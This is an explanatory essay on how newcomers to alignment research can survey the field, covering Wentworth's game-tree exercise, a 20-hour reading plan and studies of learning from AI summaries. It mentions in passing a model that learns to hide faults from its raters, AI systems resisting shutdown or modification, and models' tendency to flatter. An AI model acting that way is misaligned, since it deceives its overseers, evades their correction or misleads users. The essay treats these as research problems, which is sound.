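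On 1 May 2026, Conley stopped updating the list, having concluded that the best way to find reference works is now to ask a large language model. Conley suggests pasting in the whole page and asking for more works on a given subject. This makes lists much easier to find, but the reader still has to name the subject. To discover subjects they have never heard of, they would need to ask for something broader, such as a classification of all academic fields, and read all of it. When LessWrong's moderators curated the collection in 2025, they suggested loading a reference work into a language model before asking it for tutoring.

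Wentworth returned to his company survey in *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* (2025). He contrasts "king power", which comes from directing other people, with "wizard power", which comes from being able to do things oneself, such as welding, coding or editing bacterial genes. Deep knowledge of a bureaucracy or of case law also counts as wizard power. He wishes for a weekend conference where people would build these abilities together. His proposed sessions include reading the 100 annual reports, the entire US government manual, or a day's issue of the Federal Register, where the government publishes new rules. A group could divide up the reports and question each other about them, which might help people who would find it dull to read them alone.

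In the comments, people disagreed about whether broad knowledge helps with AI safety. A researcher at Redwood Research, an organization that studies how to deploy powerful AI systems that may be misaligned, had spent much of their twenties learning computer science and science and found it helpful. But they thought that learning to make vaccines or use design software would clearly make them less effective at reducing AI risk. They thought very general knowledge was mainly useful for deciding which fields deserve effort, and that specialists make most of the technical advances. Wentworth disagreed, at least about ageing, where he thought the best way to make a cure more likely was to learn all the relevant sciences personally. Another commenter, who does theoretical alignment research, liked the ideal but feared becoming a dabbler who half-understands many fields and starts projects that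 any expert could see would fail.

These objections apply more to practical skills, which take months to learn, than to surveys, which take far less time. The Redwood researcher grants that broad knowledge is useful for choosing between fields, which is also what a quick survey is best suited to.

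## How should someone entering alignment research survey the field?

A newcomer to alignment research has to choose between dozens of lines of work. They can read broadly across alignment itself, to learn what others have tried, or across other sciences, to find tools that few alignment researchers have. Wentworth recommends both in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 2021 guide for people who want to set their own research agenda. (Its advice on grants describes the funding of that time and is out of date.)

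Wentworth suggests that newcomers at least skim the main approaches to alignment, then read more about those closest to the direction they want to take. This helps them avoid strategies that have already failed and learn enough jargon to explain their own ideas. Much of the material is on LessWrong, where readers can post questions and summaries in the comments and often get a reply.

Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field is having no idea what its bottlenecks are, or how their work would address them. He recommends that newcomers ask what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them. These questions are inspired by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who asked chemists at Bell Labs why they weren't working on the important problems in their field. A newcomer can't answer either question from a list of approaches,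 because it shows what people are doing and not which problems hold up the rest.

Reading across other sciences can help newcomers find ideas that others haven't tried. Shimi had observed that people who try to take a new direction usually pick the most obvious one, which everyone has tried. To avoid this, Wentworth advises newcomers to use knowledge, or a combination of knowledge, that others in the field lack. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns that if someone knows only programming and some machine learning, their idea has quite possibly been done before.

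This takes much longer than skimming alignment posts. In *MATS Models*, an account of his teaching in the summer of 2022, Wentworth guessed that people could in principle get 80% of the value of a large amount of technical knowledge from "framing" exercises. In one of these, a person looks for three examples of stable equilibrium unlike any they have thought of before. But somebody would first have to study all the subjects in full to pick out the concepts for the exercises. By December 2024, after trying to train people, he had concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. A course catalogue can therefore help a newcomer decide which science to study, but they still have to study it, whereas a survey of alignment work gets them much closer to what they need at the start.

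### Turning a list into a set of bottlenecks

One exercise in *MATS Models* is the "Game Tree of Alignment", named after the branching diagrams of moves and replies in games like chess. The players are humanity and Nature. Participants list strategies for aligning AI systems, then ways each strategy could fail, then patches for the failures, then ways the patches could fail, and so on. If a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, they go through the evidence for and against it. When the tree becomes unmanageable, they look for problems or strategies that appear on many branches and merge them.

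To take an example that isn't Wentworth's, one strategy is to train an AI system on people's ratings of its work. This fails if the system learns to hide faults that the raters can't see. A patch is to look for the system's internal representation of those faults, but this fails if nobody can tell which internal patterns to look for. Another strategy is to give the system a goal, such as protecting a forest. This fails if the system's internal concept of a forest is "whatever looks green in satellite images". A patch is to tie the goal to the right internal concept, but somebody has to find that concept first.

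Both branches lead to what alignment researchers call ontology identification, the problem of matching a system's internal concepts to what people mean. Wentworth says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all came to work on essentially this problem by very different paths. He hopes the exercise will get newcomers there sooner, because he thinks most of them waste years on dead ends and less valuable subproblems.

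Wentworth's evidence is that Christiano reached the problem within months of adopting a similar method, after years on other approaches. This is a single case, and Wentworth himself judged the earlier approaches to be dead ends. The result also depends on who builds the tree. Newcomers may abandon a strategy over a failure that an expert could fix, or accept a patch that experts know doesn't work.

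About 15 people in the 2022 programme built a tree together as a giant nested list in a Google document. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He thought it might help to assign some people to attack the ideas, or to organize the tree better, perhaps with sticky notes on a wall.

The complaints are understandable given the number of entries. Ten strategies, with three failures per strategy, two patches per failure and three failures per patch, make 10 + 30 + 60 + 180 = 280 entries. Four strategies would make 112 entries, which is probably enough for one person.

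A commenter had trouble imagining how to start the exercise and suggested first listing the common alignment approaches, then why each doesn't work. Wentworth agreed that this was a great place to start. A survey can supply the list of approaches.

### A 20-hour survey

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a suitable list. It organizes 800 links and is partly meant to orient new researchers. The team spent about two hours on each entry. The entry on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. It also lists researchers, funders, one critique and 18 outputs, and estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning full-time.

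The review's *Methodology* page gives the number of research agendas as about 70. An agenda is a group of papers and people with similar methods or aims. Reading all 800 links at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours. The schedule below takes 20 hours, based on assumed times for each step.

| Step | Number | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an entry and write two lines about it | 70 agendas | 5 | 5 h 50 min |
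| Look up unfamiliar agendas and recurring terms | 30 | 5 | 2 h 30 min |
| Read the introduction of one paper, and one critique | 10 agendas | 40 | 6 h 40 min |
| Compare the review with a second list | 1 | 60 | 1 h |
| Build a small game tree and look for bottlenecks | 1 | 240 | 4 h |
| Total | | | 20 h |

Five minutes should be enough for most entries, since the draft was about 80 pages long, or a little over a page per agenda. The two lines should state which problem the agenda would solve and one way it could fail, so that they can be added directly to the game tree.

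The rule for when to look something up combines the rules Wentworth used for Nature and for course catalogues. A technical term can wait until it has appeared in three entries. An agenda has only one entry, so the reader should look it up at once if they can't write the two lines about it. Arb Research found that technical critiques were fairly rare and thinks its coverage of them is probably poor. If an agenda has no critique, the reader can use the time they would have spent reading one to look for the agenda's weakest assumption.

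The hardest choice is which ten agendas to read more about. The number of papers or researchers on an agenda may be a poor guide, although Wentworth used a similar measure when he chose the companies with the most assets. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" he published in December 2024, he argues that most AI safety researchers work on problems because they are easy. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

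Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most researchers end up on problems where progress is easy, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could also be the right ones. On this account, the number of people working on an agenda is not evidence for or against it.

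Reviewers disagreed about the postmortem. One gave it −4 points, arguing that much of this "streetlighting" is sensible prioritization of problems that people can make progress on. They also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS. Another gave it +4 and found the description of streetlighting insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following a well-developed curiosity. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and links to other posts for the arguments. The postmortem is therefore a good reason not to rank agendas by size, but it doesn't show which ones to drop.

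Sorting by problem seems better. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, matches agendas to the problems they might help solve. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 for the tendency of AI systems with goals to resist shutdown or modification. A reader could take one or two agendas from each problem, so that the crowded problems don't fill all ten places. However, the problems come from one view of the field, and the matches are the team's best guesses.

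The second list helps with what the review leaves out. Arb Research excludes misuse and policy from the review, and says it mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025, and the team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, covers subjects such as predicting AI's downstream impact and building secure infrastructure for evaluations. It lists what researchers ought to do, so a priority with no matching agenda in the review, which lists current work, may be a gap worth investigating. The space a subject gets is not a good guide either. In *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher warns that the detail on each topic mostly reflects their own familiarity with it.

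### When to stop reading and start a project

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he tells newcomers to learn the minimum as fast as possible, in a month at most, and then learn the rest by doing research. He suggests starting with throwaway projects of one to five days each and moving on to more ambitious ones after two to four weeks. He says academic types often make the mistake of spending months reading papers before writing any code.

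Nanda and Wentworth agree on more than this suggests. Nanda also advises newcomers to "go breadth-first" while learning the basics, and a 20-hour survey would take only about half a week of that month. Wentworth's 2021 guide advises people who already have a broad technical background to try working on the problem and see how it goes. He also suggests that students try a summer research project to find out which tools are useful.

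Nanda and Wentworth differ on how carefully a beginner should choose a problem. Nanda advises beginners to ignore "research taste", the intuition for which ideas are promising, until they have learned skills that give faster feedback. Wentworth wants people to have some idea of the bottlenecks early on. Some of this difference comes from their subjects. Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes, while someone working on a theory of agency may wait months to find out whether an idea is good. But fast feedback may also be why people like Bob stay on easy problems.

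The risk is small for a five-day project and much larger for a year-long one. It seems best to start small projects during the survey or right after it, and to build the game tree before committing to a long one. Wentworth later thought that he and Aysajan had spent too much time choosing problems at the beginning of their apprenticeship, which also supports starting early.

One reader asked Nanda whether choosing between agendas should take hours, days or weeks. He replied that a weekend project probably teaches people more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading does. He made an exception for people who prioritize thinking deeply about how research would make AI safer, because trying things out helps less with that. He also thought it was valuable to understand the key recent papers in each subfield. A survey is most useful for these last two purposes.

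### Letting a language model do the reading

In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), Wentworth, who doesn't work in that field, suggested surveying the US Federal Register by reading all its proposed rules and calls for public comment. He would pick out those relevant to AI, AI chips or cloud computing, and submit comments arguing for the versions that would most reduce the risk of human extinction. He would do this before any lobbying, because he didn't know which rules were on the way. He thought language models could help a lot by searching the very long daily releases for relevant items.

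Wentworth had already made a discovery by reading a rule closely. In a US regulation on portable air conditioners, the regulators' reply to a manufacturer's complaint pointed to a change in the test conditions. He looked it up and found that the efficiency rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions where the outdoor air was only 3°F hotter than the indoor air. This made an inefficient type of air conditioner look much better than it would in realistic use.

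The Federal Register survey differs from the 2020 exercises because new rules keep arriving and the reader knows roughly what they want to find. A model is well suited to filtering for a known subject. But the reader never sees what it filters out, so they could miss a rule about electricity connections that affects data centres but never mentions AI.

Someone who uses a model to filter documents can check a random sample of the ones it rejects, although a small sample doesn't prove much. If the model rejects 1,000 documents and the reader checks 50 without finding a relevant one, up to about 6% of the rejects, or 60 documents, could still be relevant at the 95% confidence level. Checking 300 without finding one would lower the limit to about 1%, or 10 documents.

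Arb Research ran into this problem when it made the *Shallow review*. The team collected over 3,000 links and had a language model filter them for relevance and assign them to agendas, but the results had systematic omissions. They ended up reviewing by hand all the links that passed a deliberately cautious filter. They also asked AI to revise their list of agendas to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good. This was in 2025, and newer models may well do better.

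Someone who leaves the reading to a language model may also learn less. Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, in which people learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web search. Those who used the summary tended to develop shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun think this is because the summary users didn't have to find and combine sources themselves.

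Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated this advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. They therefore had much less reason to make an effort than someone choosing a career.

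Other studies are more favourable to AI. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of learning with 20 participants. The language model led to richer interactions but not to broadly better learning. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood research better from AI-generated summaries they could ask questions about than from human-written summaries that didn't allow questions. The AI summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, all of which link language model use to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge.

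The results seem to depend partly on how much work the learner still does. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes an experiment in which high-school students studied for a reading test they took three days later. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only asked a chatbot questions. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes another experiment, in which people who watched educational videos did better on an immediate test if they also had an AI-generated summary or mind map, but the AI material was added to the video and did not replace it.

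None of these experiments tested people surveying a whole field. A survey involves little close reading anyway, so using a model may do less harm than it did in Melumad and Yun's experiments. But the *Shallow review* is itself other people's summary, and someone who reads only its entries may gain the same shallow knowledge. This is a good reason to write the two lines without help and to read the ten papers and critiques in the original.

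Readers can still use a model to explain terms and check their understanding. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda suggests giving a model a review of interpretability techniques, describing one's understanding of each technique to it, and revising the descriptions until they are all correct. Because models tend to flatter, he recommends telling the model that someone else wrote the description and that it seems wrong.
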